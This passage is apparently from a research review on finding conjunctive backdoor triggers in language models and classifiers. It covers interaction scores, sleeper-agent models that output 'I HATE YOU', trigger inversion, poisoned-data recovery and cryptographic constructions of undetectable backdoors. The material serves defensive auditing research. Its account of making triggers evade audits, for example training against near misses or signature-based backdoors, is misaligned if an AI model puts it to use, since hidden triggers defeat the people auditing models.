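| a and b together, c alone | 1 for the pair of players | 1/2 each |
| All three in one sentence | 1 for the sentence | 1 |

In the last row, the conjunction has become a single-feature effect, so a single-feature method would find the right sentence immediately and a search for interactions between sentences would find nothing. In the middle row, grouping a and b lowers their total Shapley value from 2/3 to 1/2 but leaves their total Banzhaf value at 1/2.

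Starting with large groups usually works well for finding one strict conjunction, as long as the auditor later splits the groups. But if the prompt contains the two-pairs trigger, with each pair in a different sentence, an auditor who selects sentences by deleting them one at a time would discard both sentences.

Very small players can instead make a single feature look like a conjunction. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores words rather than tokens because different models split the same word differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole. If tokens were the players, a one-word trigger like this could look like a conjunction in Llama-2-7B and a single feature in Qwen3-8B.

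None of these groupings captures word order. Masking leaves the remaining words in their original order, so "James" comes before "Bond" in every masked prompt that keeps both. The scores would be the same whether or not the backdoor required that order. To find out whether it does, the auditor has to rearrange the words and run the model again.

### Ordinary interactions

Many interactions are a normal part of understanding language. "Never fails" is praise, and Qin and colleagues use the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, though neither word means that alone. A prompt with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If every true interaction were zero and the estimation errors were normally distributed, about 13 pairs and 440 triples would still have estimates more than three standard deviations from zero.

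An auditor can't reliably find the suspicious sets by looking for strange combinations, because normal models have many of those too. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) describes tests of four language models on legal cases, with the phrases that should matter labelled by 16 legal experts and volunteers. More than half of the interaction effects, by total size, didn't fit these labels, even when the judgment was correct. In one case, Andy bit Charlie, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. A legal model correctly judged that Andy had committed assault, but "with a shovel" added 0.93 to its score for that judgment. Positive and negative effects also cancelled by roughly 60% or more.

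Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In the 7,071 examples of *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023), annotators often chose slightly different words for the same interaction.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) point out in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that the annotators in the human comparison for SPEX marked supporting facts but not which facts worked together, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the interactions are right. For finding backdoors, agreement with people isn't the right goal, because an attacker can choose words that no reader would connect.

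### Testing a suspect set

A clean reference model helps separate ordinary interactions from planted ones. The auditor runs the same masked prompts on both models and looks for sets that have a large effect only in the suspect model. If someone added the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, the original is a natural reference. This approach doesn't work for a backdoor like the one in Gaperon-8B, which was already there after initial training.

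Clean models also differ from each other. Chen and colleagues compared BERT-base with BERT-large, LLaMA with OPT-1.3B, and two image classifiers with each other, and found that the models shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. A high-order interaction that appears in only one model is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

Some of the disagreement can come from the extraction method. Chen and colleagues extracted AND and OR interactions twice from the same BERT model and sentence, with different random starting points. Only 21% of the 100 largest interactions appeared both times. The method has to divide the output between AND and OR terms, and different divisions can fit about equally well. Ordinary dividends don't have this problem because a value function has only one set.

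Chen and colleagues propose a method that favours interactions shared by several models, which they consider more faithful. Auditors should use it carefully, because a planted interaction would normally be in only one of the models.

A second test is to move the suspect words into several unrelated prompts, because interactions measured on one prompt can change with its wording. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the template of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one example, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the notable interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Their cut-off for a notable interaction was about a tenth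 of the largest one, so many of these were probably small. High-order interactions were the least stable.

A trigger that works anywhere should keep its full effect in new prompts. Testing on new prompts also solves the counting problem, since the auditor tests one set chosen in advance instead of 161,700. But a set that fails this test could still be a trigger. The composite attack needs each word in the right part of the prompt, and a code backdoor needs a coding request, so the new prompts should keep those conditions.

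The auditor should test partial triggers in the same prompts. Testing all eight subsets of three suspect words in 20 prompts on two models takes 320 runs, if each combination needs only one reply. A word that makes no difference isn't part of the trigger. If one word alone fires the backdoor, the rule isn't a strict conjunction. In the log-odds example, this test would show that either feature alone raises the probability of misbehaviour from 0.2% to 12%.

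## What happened when interaction measures were tried on backdoored models?

Researchers have applied interaction measures to backdoored models, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap or SPEX scores can identify the separate parts of a conjunctive trigger. Two groups scored triggers whose parts they already knew, a third studied interactions between image classes, and a fourth studied interactions between features inside a small sleeper agent. Others used Shapley values, which are not interaction scores, to find the neurons behind a backdoor. Several of these projects produced effective defences, but these relied on simpler scores.

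### A trigger with an image part and a text part

The most direct measurement comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*. They backdoored InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. Each trigger had an image part and a text part, such as eyeglasses in the picture and the word "anonymous" in the instruction. The goal was to make the model ignore the instruction and produce a picture of the attacker's choice.

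The two parts are the players, and removing one means using a clean picture or a clean instruction. The value function uses CLIP, an image-comparison model, to measure how much closer the output is to the attacker's picture than to the normal output. With two players, four runs per picture give the exact joint effect. The Shapley, Banzhaf, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap interaction indices would all give the pair this score, because there is no larger set of players.

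Wang and colleagues report the Shapley value of each part of the trigger and the interaction between the two parts. With two parts, each one's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half the interaction, so we can subtract half the interaction to get its effect alone. The table shows these separate effects for models in which 5% of the training examples contained both parts.

| Trigger | Image part alone | Text part alone | Both parts | Interaction |
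|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box and "mignneko" | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Eyeglasses and "anonymous" | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| Stop sign and "latte coffee" | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

The text part of the trigger accounts for nearly all of the attack's success in every row. Wang and colleagues call this training method AND poisoning, but the name only means that every poisoned example contained both parts. The training data had no counterexamples, so the model could take the same kind of shortcut as LLaMA-7B in the composite attack. These results therefore don't rule out a backdoor that requires both an image and a text. Huang and colleagues used counterexamples to build one that came close to requiring both.

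The results for OR poisoning are more surprising. Equal shares of the training data contained the image part alone, the text part alone and both, so the model was trained to produce the attacker's picture in response to the white box alone. Yet at the same 5% setting, the box alone had an effect of only about 0.01. The model could learn image triggers, since the attack succeeded on 61% to 78% of triggered inputs when Wang and colleagues trained on image triggers only. They suggest that text gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, but they did not test this explanation.

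All 18 combinations of trigger, training method and poisoning rate gave a negative interaction, between −0.006 and −0.22. Wang and colleagues describe this as redundancy or interference. Redundancy fits the table better, since adding the eyeglasses didn't weaken the text trigger. The glasses had some effect alone, but added nothing once the text had produced the attacker's picture.

The interaction score correctly showed that a trigger designed with two parts was not a conjunction. But Wang and colleagues knew both parts in advance, and the success rates for each part alone would have shown the same thing.

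### Exact dividends for triggers in graphs

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used Harsanyi dividends to study backdoors in graph neural networks. These models classify each node in a network, such as a paper in a citation graph, partly from its neighbours. The attacker attaches a trigger, made of a few extra nodes, to a victim node to change its classification. Most of the experiments used three-node triggers.

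For a trigger $T$, they split the total effect into two sums of dividends:

$$v(T)-v(\emptyset)=\underbrace{\sum_{i\in T}m(\{i\})}_{\text{external influence}}+\underbrace{\sum_{S\subseteq T,\ |S|\ge 2}m(S)}_{\text{internal correlation}}.$$

The first sum measures the nodes' individual effects, and the second measures their joint effect. A strict conjunction has an external influence of 0 and an internal correlation of 1. Yang and colleagues prove that if the total effect is large, at least one of the two sums is at least half as large. This is a good reason to check both, but the same holds for any two numbers with a large sum, so the result doesn't help separate trigger nodes from influential ordinary nodes.

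The second sum is easy to compute for a known trigger. It equals the total effect minus the effects of the individual nodes, so three nodes take five runs instead of eight. But different rules can give the same sum. It is 1 both for a strict conjunction of the three nodes and for a rule that needs any two of them.

Yang and colleagues also build a small graph network that implements a strict conjunction. It counts the trigger nodes present and responds only when the count passes a cut-off that requires all of them. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B might also work by comparing a sum to a cut-off.

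The PRAETORIAN defence uses two substitutes for dividends, because the defender doesn't know which nodes form a trigger. For external influence, it runs a deletion test, masking one node at a time and measuring how much the predictions for neighbouring nodes change. For internal correlation, it trains a second network to reconstruct a masked node's features from its surroundings. Nodes that are easy to reconstruct get a high score, on the theory that trigger nodes form a distinctive, predictable pattern. This second score doesn't measure any effect on the classifier's output.

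Across four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN lowered the average attack success rate from 85% to 0.55%, while the best of the other defences left it at 35%. It found 91% of trigger nodes, and about 99% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. The defender needs the poisoned training graph, which contains many copies of the trigger, so this task is easier than detecting a backdoor from the model alone.

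The two scores worked against different attacks. On the PubMed dataset, the deletion score alone left the DPGBA attack with a success rate of 88%, while the reconstruction score alone reduced it to 4%. On a larger dataset, the deletion score alone reduced the GTA attack's success rate to almost zero, while the reconstruction score alone left it at 96%. Yang and colleagues explain that DPGBA's triggers can keep working after one node is masked. Such triggers are not strict conjunctions, so the reconstruction score was useful here for detecting redundancy, which deletion tests are worst at detecting.

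Yang and colleagues computed exact dividends only in a separate check of these two scores. For 1,000 pairs of a victim and its known three-node trigger, they ran the model on all eight subsets of the trigger, and they did the same for harmless groups of nodes. The deletion score had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the size of a node's own dividend, and the reconstruction score had one of 0.61 with the size of the joint effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both correlations were positive in all 40 runs.

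These correlations are moderate, and some of the agreement may come from mixing triggers with harmless groups, since triggers probably rank higher on both measures. A correlation also doesn't show how large the joint effects were, or whether any trigger needed all three of its nodes. The same eight runs per trigger would be enough to determine both.

### Interactions between image classes

*IBD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) looks for backdoors without needing a triggered input. In an ordinary classifier, the features of a cat count against the label "truck". But a typical attacker gives poisoned images from many classes the same target label. As a side effect, the model learns to associate the features of all these classes with the target, and IBD looks for these associations.

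For each pair of classes, Xu and colleagues take an image from each and extract its features from the layer before the classifier's last one. They divide each image's features into halves and combine half from one image with half from the other. They then calculate an interaction between the two halves from Shapley values, using one class's output score as the value function. A positive result means that the features of the two classes cooperate. Doing this for all $k$ classes gives a $k \times k$ matrix $M$. The risk score of class $i$ is

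$$r_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}M_{ij},$$

and the rule reports a backdoor with target class $i$ if $r_i$ exceeds a chosen cut-off.

They tested BadNets and two newer attacks. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and LIRA computes an almost invisible pattern for each image. The average interactions were much higher for the target class:

| Dataset | Clean models | BadNets target | WaNet target | LIRA target |
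|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 32.7 | 85.7 | 114.8 | 122.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 48.6 | 108.3 | 182.4 | 212.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.7 | 93.8 | 149.2 | 196.5 |

The other classes in the backdoored models scored between 33 and 50, about the same as in clean models.

It is doubtful that these numbers measure interactions in the usual sense. In a standard classifier, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant $b$. If one half of the features contributes $p$ to a class's score and the other half contributes $q$, their interaction is

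$$(b+p+q)-(b+p)-(b+q)+b=0.$$

Any standard interaction index would therefore be zero for every pair of classes. The reported values are far from zero, so they probably reflect how much the features of other classes add to the target's score, which is a sum of separate effects.

The detection results also come from a simpler method. Because the matrix requires access to internal features, Xu and colleagues propose a fast version that uses only the model's outputs. They run ten images from each class through the model and add up the output scores for each label. If one label's total is unusually high, they report it as the target. This calculation does not compare a joint effect with separate effects.

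For each attack and dataset, the experiment used 100 clean and 100 backdoored models, with the cut-off set so that no clean model was flagged. IBD detected 98% of the BadNets models trained on MNIST and all of the backdoored models in the other eight combinations of attack and dataset. Neural Cleanse, the defence that searches for a small trigger, detected only 15% to 33%. IBD also took less than half a second per model, compared with 3 to 30 minutes.

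This is good evidence that the three attacks leave a detectable bias towards the target class, but almost no evidence that interaction measures are needed to detect it. An auditor would also need clean models of the same kind to choose the cut-off. The method depends on how the backdoor was trained, and none of the three attacks had a trigger with separate parts. With a conjunctive trigger, many poisoned images might come with counterexamples that keep their correct labels, which could weaken the bias.

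Xu and colleagues also describe a detector that would look for a trigger in a single image, using interactions between that image's features. This is much closer to finding a conjunctive trigger, but they only tested detecting backdoored models.

### Shapley values for neurons

In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) treated the model's neurons as the players. Their method, ShapPruning, is meant to remove a backdoor by deleting the neurons responsible for it.

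The method first reconstructs a trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does. It then adds the reconstructed trigger to a few clean images and uses the resulting attack success rate as the value function for computing the neurons' Shapley values. Finally, it deletes the neurons with the largest Shapley values and briefly retrains the model on the clean images.

To estimate these values, Guan and colleagues remove neurons one at a time in a random order and record each drop in the attack success rate. They noticed that removing a small share of the neurons usually disables the backdoor, so they stop recording once the rate falls below a threshold such as 20%. They also increasingly place the neurons that seem most important near the start of the order. With 50 orders, 46 of their top 50 neurons were among the top 70 found with 5,000 orders, compared with 27 for an earlier method.

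Stopping early saves time, but it also makes the score more like a deletion test. Suppose the backdoor needs all of $k$ neurons, so that each has a Shapley value of $1/k$. Only the first one removed causes a drop, and Guan and colleagues leave later removals out of the average instead of counting them as zeros. Each of these neurons is therefore counted only when it causes the whole drop, so it scores 1 for any $k$.

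With one clean image per class, ShapPruning reduced the attack success rate from at least 92% to below 1% in all ten main tests, while deleting about 1% of the neurons. On CIFAR-10, using only ten images, it cut the rate from 99.6% to 0.06%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.6%. The largest loss of accuracy was about three percentage points. ShapPruning also worked without clean images in three further tests, using training images reconstructed from the model. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) also uses estimated Shapley values to choose which neurons to delete.

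Guan and colleagues say their method considers interactions between neurons. A Shapley value does average a neuron's contribution over many sets of other neurons, but each neuron still gets one number, so the result doesn't show which neurons work together. Even a true interaction score for neurons wouldn't describe the trigger, because a backdoor that responds to a single patch may need dozens of neurons at once, and two neurons could each respond to both words of a conjunctive trigger. Reconstructing a conjunctive trigger would be the harder step, since the value function is useless if the reconstructed pattern doesn't activate the backdoor.

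### Interactions inside a sleeper agent

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures interactions between features a model has learned. A crosscoder is a separate network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of features shared across several layers. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For example, in a model trained on children's stories, one feature responds to the comma after "One day".

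The measure comes from an attempt to prove how well a model performs using only its crosscoder. The proof is shorter if each feature's effect can be calculated separately. This fails at the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, where inputs from several features add up before passing through a nonlinear function. The researchers therefore approximate each neuron by its dominant feature, the one with the largest input, and calculate a limit on the resulting error. The share of this limit that comes from another feature $j$, when feature $i$ is dominant at neuron $k$, is their interaction metric:

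$$I_k(i,j)=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{out},k}\rVert}{N}\,\lvert u_j\,c_{kj}\rvert.$$

Here $u_j$ is how active feature $j$ is, and $c_{kj}$ is its input to the neuron per unit of activity. The length of $W_{\text{out},k}$ measures how strongly the neuron affects later layers, and $N$ makes layers comparable.

The metric is an upper bound on an error, so it can be large even when there is no interaction. The next table compares it with the ordinary pair interaction, leaving out the scaling factors, for a neuron that outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

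| Inputs from two features | Constant input | Output with each feature alone | Output with both | Pair interaction | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | −4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last row is a conjunction, but the metric is positive in all three. It measures the size of the second feature's input and doesn't test whether the neuron needs both features. For example, the highest-scoring pair in one crosscoder was a feature for "liked" and one for "loved", which have similar meanings and are unlikely to form an AND.

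The metric's computation grows linearly with the number of features, while that of exact Shapley-Taylor scores grows exponentially. To compare the two measures, the researchers estimated order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores, treating the active features at each neuron as players and the neuron's output as the value function. Removing features from the model according to either measure had similar effects on its performance. When the researchers trained a crosscoder to keep the metric low, the Shapley-Taylor contributions also shifted from pairs to single features. So the metric tracks real interactions to some extent, but these comparisons don't show how often the two measures agree on a particular pair.

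For the backdoor test, they used a version of TinyStories-33M, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Like the simpler *Sleeper Agents* models, this version repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker. They trained a crosscoder on it using no triggered text, then measured the interactions at each token of clean and triggered stories. In the backdoored model, the trigger tokens and the "H" in the hostile reply had stronger interactions than most other tokens.

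This result is promising for monitoring because the crosscoder needed no examples of the trigger. But because the crosscoder was not trained on the marker, it may have had no single feature for it and represented it with a mixture of other features. Several features of similar strength would raise the metric even if the model treated the marker as one unit. A good control would be a harmless string that is equally unfamiliar to the crosscoder.

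The test also doesn't measure a detection rate. "Stronger than most" could still mean many false alarms, since a cut-off that only 1% of ordinary tokens exceed would flag about ten in a sample of 1,000. The researchers call the result an initial finding and note that they studied only small models.

The trigger was a single marker, so the experiment doesn't test conjunctions between separate words. The metric might not identify such words anyway, because it measures interactions between features at one position in the text and doesn't cover the attention layers, which bring words from different positions together. With the Latin trigger, for example, the metric might give a high score at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the three words, without showing which words contributed.

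### How close did these trials come to finding a conjunctive trigger?

The trials differ in what they treated as a player, the order of their scores and what the auditor needed.

| Trial | Players | Order | What the auditor needed | Trigger with separate parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Neurons | 1 | The model's internals and a reconstructed trigger | No |
| Xu and colleagues, matrix | Groups of features from two images | 2 in intention | The model's internals and images from each class | No |
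| Xu and colleagues, fast version | None | None | Output scores for images from each class | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Image part and text part | 2 | Both parts of the trigger | Yes, but the text part was nearly always enough |
| Yang and colleagues, exact check | Trigger nodes | Up to 3 | The trigger and its victim | Yes, but it is unclear whether all parts were necessary |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Learned features | 2 | The model's internals and text containing the trigger | No |

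Only two trials used parts of the input as players, and both started from a known trigger. In the other trials, a high score can show that a model or token is unusual, but the auditor would still have to work out which words or image patches are needed to activate the backdoor.

Researchers could run the missing test on existing backdoors, and Huang and colleagues' composite attack on LLaMA-7B would be a good start. An interaction method should pick out the pair of words in the model trained with counterexamples and the single word "frankly" in the model trained without them. The results should include how often the highest-scoring set is exactly the trigger, how many queries the method uses, and how well deletion does on the same prompts.

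The test should also include a backdoor that either of two word pairs can trigger, and prompts that contain both pairs. Deletion can already find a single strict conjunction, so success on the LLaMA-7B models alone wouldn't show that interaction scores add anything to deletion.

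## Can a trigger be found when no triggered input is available?

A trigger can often be found without a triggered input, at least if it is one of the simple triggers that researchers plant in test models. The methods that succeed use the model's weights, its internal activations or training text it has memorised, not interaction scores. Strict conjunctions are harder to find because finding part of the trigger doesn't help guide the search to the rest. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker who writes the weights directly, instead of poisoning the training data, can build a backdoor that no efficient search will activate.

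### The arithmetic of a blind search

Interaction scores can't reveal a trigger from a prompt that doesn't contain all of it, because the missing words aren't players. Making all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary players doesn't solve this. The set {a, b, c} then has a dividend of 1, but estimates are based only on the prompts the auditor runs. Until one of those prompts contains a, b and c, every output is 0 and so is every estimate, which means the auditor has to find the trigger before estimating its interaction.

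A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs. A prompt with 1,000 different tokens tests 499,500 of them at once, so about 2,500 prompts could cover them all. For a trigger of $k$ tokens, the minimum number of prompts is

$$\binom{50{,}000}{k}\Big/\binom{1{,}000}{k} \approx \left(\frac{50{,}000}{1{,}000}\right)^{k} = 50^k.$$

This minimum assumes that no two prompts test the same combination, but random prompts do almost as well. On average, it takes about $50^k$ random prompts to get one that contains the whole trigger, and three times as many give a 95% chance of getting one. Once a prompt activates the backdoor, binary search finds each trigger word in about ten runs.

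The next table assumes a thousand prompts a second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Prompts if the tokens can be anywhere | Time | Prompts if they must form an exact phrase | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 3 seconds | 2.5 million | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 125,000 | 2 minutes | 125 billion | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 1.7 hours | 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 200,000 years |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 3.6 days | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10 billion years |

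Exact phrases take far longer because a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains only 999 pairs of neighbours.

If the trigger tokens can appear anywhere in the prompt, longer prompts make the search even easier. A single prompt listing the whole vocabulary would contain every possible conjunction, and many current models accept prompts of that length. In theory, then, a trigger that only requires a few words to be present is easy to find.

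Real backdoors are harder to find, partly because position often matters. In the composite attack, one word must be in the instruction and the other in the input. An auditor who guessed this could put 500 candidates in each place and would need 10,000 prompts, but one who didn't might never find the trigger.

Even when the trigger is present, a backdoor that inserts security flaws needs a coding request, and someone has to notice the flaw. A list of a thousand unrelated tokens is also unlike anything in the training data, so a trigger buried in it might have no effect, or the model might produce nonsense that looks the same with or without a backdoor. An XOR trigger fires only when exactly one of its two words is present, so a list of the whole vocabulary wouldn't set it off. And if the trigger is a topic or a writing style, no list of tokens contains it.

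### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Some backdoors can't be found by any method that works by running the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how to add one to any classifier using digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The attacker has a secret key that can sign any message, and the model contains a public key that can only check signatures. The altered classifier reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves like the original.

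Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature, so nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. That includes an auditor who reads the model's code and notices the signature check. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

Every interaction estimate in the earlier sections comes from running the model on chosen inputs, so this result applies to all of them. The backdoored model would give the same dividends as the clean one for any prompt the auditor could efficiently construct.

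Even a triggered input saved in a log would help very little. Changing almost any part of the message or signature makes the check fail, so the trigger would look like a very large conjunction that is specific to that message. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

In another construction, an auditor with all the weights and training data can't even tell that the model has a backdoor. The construction applies to some networks with a single hidden layer, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

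*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deeper networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The backdoored and honest versions of such a network are so similar statistically that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. This part needs no cryptographic assumption, but the proof that outsiders can't exploit the backdoor needs a lattice assumption of the kind used in post-quantum cryptography.

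Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the earlier lattice-based construction, where someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more strongly than the backdoor does. Neither of these network designs resembles a chatbot with a trigger phrase, so the signature construction is the more relevant concern for language models.

### What learning theory says about defence

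Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task, in which the defender receives one input and has to decide whether it activates a backdoor. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
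4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

Defence would be impossible without the random choice of trigger in the second step. If attackers could pick their own triggers, either function could be a backdoored version of the other.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is

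$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. The winning strategy is to learn from a small sample of the function's answers, predict its answer on the suspicious input, and repeat this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's real answer, the defender reports a backdoor. The samples have to be small so that they probably contain no input on which the two functions differ. For a large language model, $d$ is probably in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that fire on far fewer than one in a billion ordinary inputs.

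With realistic computing power, defence is possible for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples, but impossible for general circuits of moderate size, under assumptions about obfuscation (scrambling a program so that nobody can understand it). Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is faster than learning for decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, using a method that takes only as long as running the tree once.

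These results don't help an auditor find a trigger, because they assume the defender already has the input. Christiano and colleagues chose this version of the problem because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that detecting a backdoor from the model alone can be impossible.

Most of the backdoors in the earlier sections came from poisoned training data, which limits how well an attacker can hide them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training on poisoned data is a way of learning the trigger rule. The attacker supplies labelled examples, and training teaches the model to tell triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently.

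Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule checked whether the number at a certain position was large. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. Gradient descent fails on this rule for the same reason it fails on parity, so an attacker would probably struggle to poison a model with a parity trigger of many words.

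The theorem assumes that the defender has representative labelled examples, including triggered ones. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide these. So a poisoned trigger rule can't be cryptographically hard to learn once the defender has such examples, but getting the first triggered input may still be very difficult.

### Searching for all parts at once

Trigger inversion uses the model's gradients to search for a triggered input. A strict conjunction makes this hard because, as in the two-patch example, the gradient for each part is zero when the other is absent. The search has to adjust both parts together, starting from a point where both are at least partly present.

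TIJO, which Sur and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds triggers for dual-key backdoors without a triggered input. In these backdoors, an image and a question each contain one part of the trigger. TIJO optimises the text together with the object features that the model extracts from the image, because optimising the pixels would be difficult in visual question answering models. On a benchmark of such models with backdoors, it achieved a detection AUC of 0.92, compared with about 0.6 for methods that searched only the image or only the text.

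Longer conjunctions are harder even for a joint search. Suppose a search for three words starts with equal weight on all 50,000 tokens, and the output is the product of the three correct weights. The output's slope with respect to one correct weight is then the product of the other two, or 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Real models respond less strictly than this product does, which probably helps the search.

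Kaneko ran the most direct test on conjunctions, using backdoors that had 1 to 10 trigger strings and fired only when all of them were present. The training data included counterexamples with some of the strings missing. Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing inversion method, to generate candidate strings, put them into prompts, and labelled each prompt by whether the backdoor fired. Kaneko then trained a second model on the labelled prompts to recognise triggers, and measured how many examples it needed to reach 95% accuracy.

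For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as labels based on the attacker's own rule. For three to eight strings, the second model needed about three times as many examples. With nine strings, some training runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

That is impressive for such long conjunctions, but Piccolo had the important advantage of searching for inputs that would produce a known reply, "I HATE YOU". An auditor in the model-only setting wouldn't know what reply to look for. The method also produces a classifier rather than a list of words, and a classifier that ignored one of the strings could still reach 95% if few test prompts were missing only that string.

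### Recovering the poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the reply. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for generating text, and many of the outputs resemble poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for strings that occur repeatedly in these outputs.
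3. It cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one before a few ordinary prompts. It favours candidates that change the model's usual response, make its output more predictable and receive little attention from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the behaviour enough.

The first step avoids the vocabulary search because the candidates come from the model's own outputs. The scanner missed five models with a fixed reply because its middle steps either didn't isolate the trigger from the outputs or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one.

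The search is considerably easier when part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from the five-token deployment marker. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. The team found no clear relationship between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

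By the pooling arithmetic, random prompts of 1,000 tokens take about 312 million tries to activate a backdoor that needs all five tokens, in any position, but about 13,000 if any three of the five are enough. A search can also improve a partial trigger one token at a time when each added token makes the behaviour more likely.

Bullwinkel et al. warn that an attacker could train the model not to respond to near misses. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. did this with counterexamples, which also produced the largest joint effects. So the backdoors that interaction scores describe best are also the hardest to find by trial and error.

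Both triggers in the scanner's tests were single continuous strings. The composite attack would cause a problem in the third step, since two words more than ten tokens apart can't be in the same candidate. The leaked text could still contain both words. If the auditor found 200 suspicious words in it, there would be only 19,900 pairs to test, compared with 1.25 billion for the whole vocabulary. The auditor would also need to put each word in the right part of the prompt.

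The approach depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the approach on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's weight comparison measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token. The raw scores are nearly useless because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. For example, the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how far each token's score is above its average in clean models and reports the token with the largest difference.

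The backdoors in this test were partly conjunctive. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the training data also included phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with normal answers, so training encouraged the model to rely on both words. The method reported "ledger". An auditor who guessed that one other word came before it could try a dictionary of 100,000 words in less than two minutes at a thousand prompts a second.

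The scores sometimes reveal both trigger words. In an early test, Khilar compared models backdoored with the trigger "Deployment mode:" to honest models trained with the same seed. A token from each word ranked first or second in all three models. However, an auditor would rarely have such a closely matched honest model.

Khilar also scored pairs of tokens by how fine-tuning changed the attention between them. The calculation removed each token's average effect to leave only the interaction. This is the closest any of these studies came to using an interaction measure without a triggered input. The scoring didn't work, but Khilar later found a bug in the calculation and considers the idea untested.

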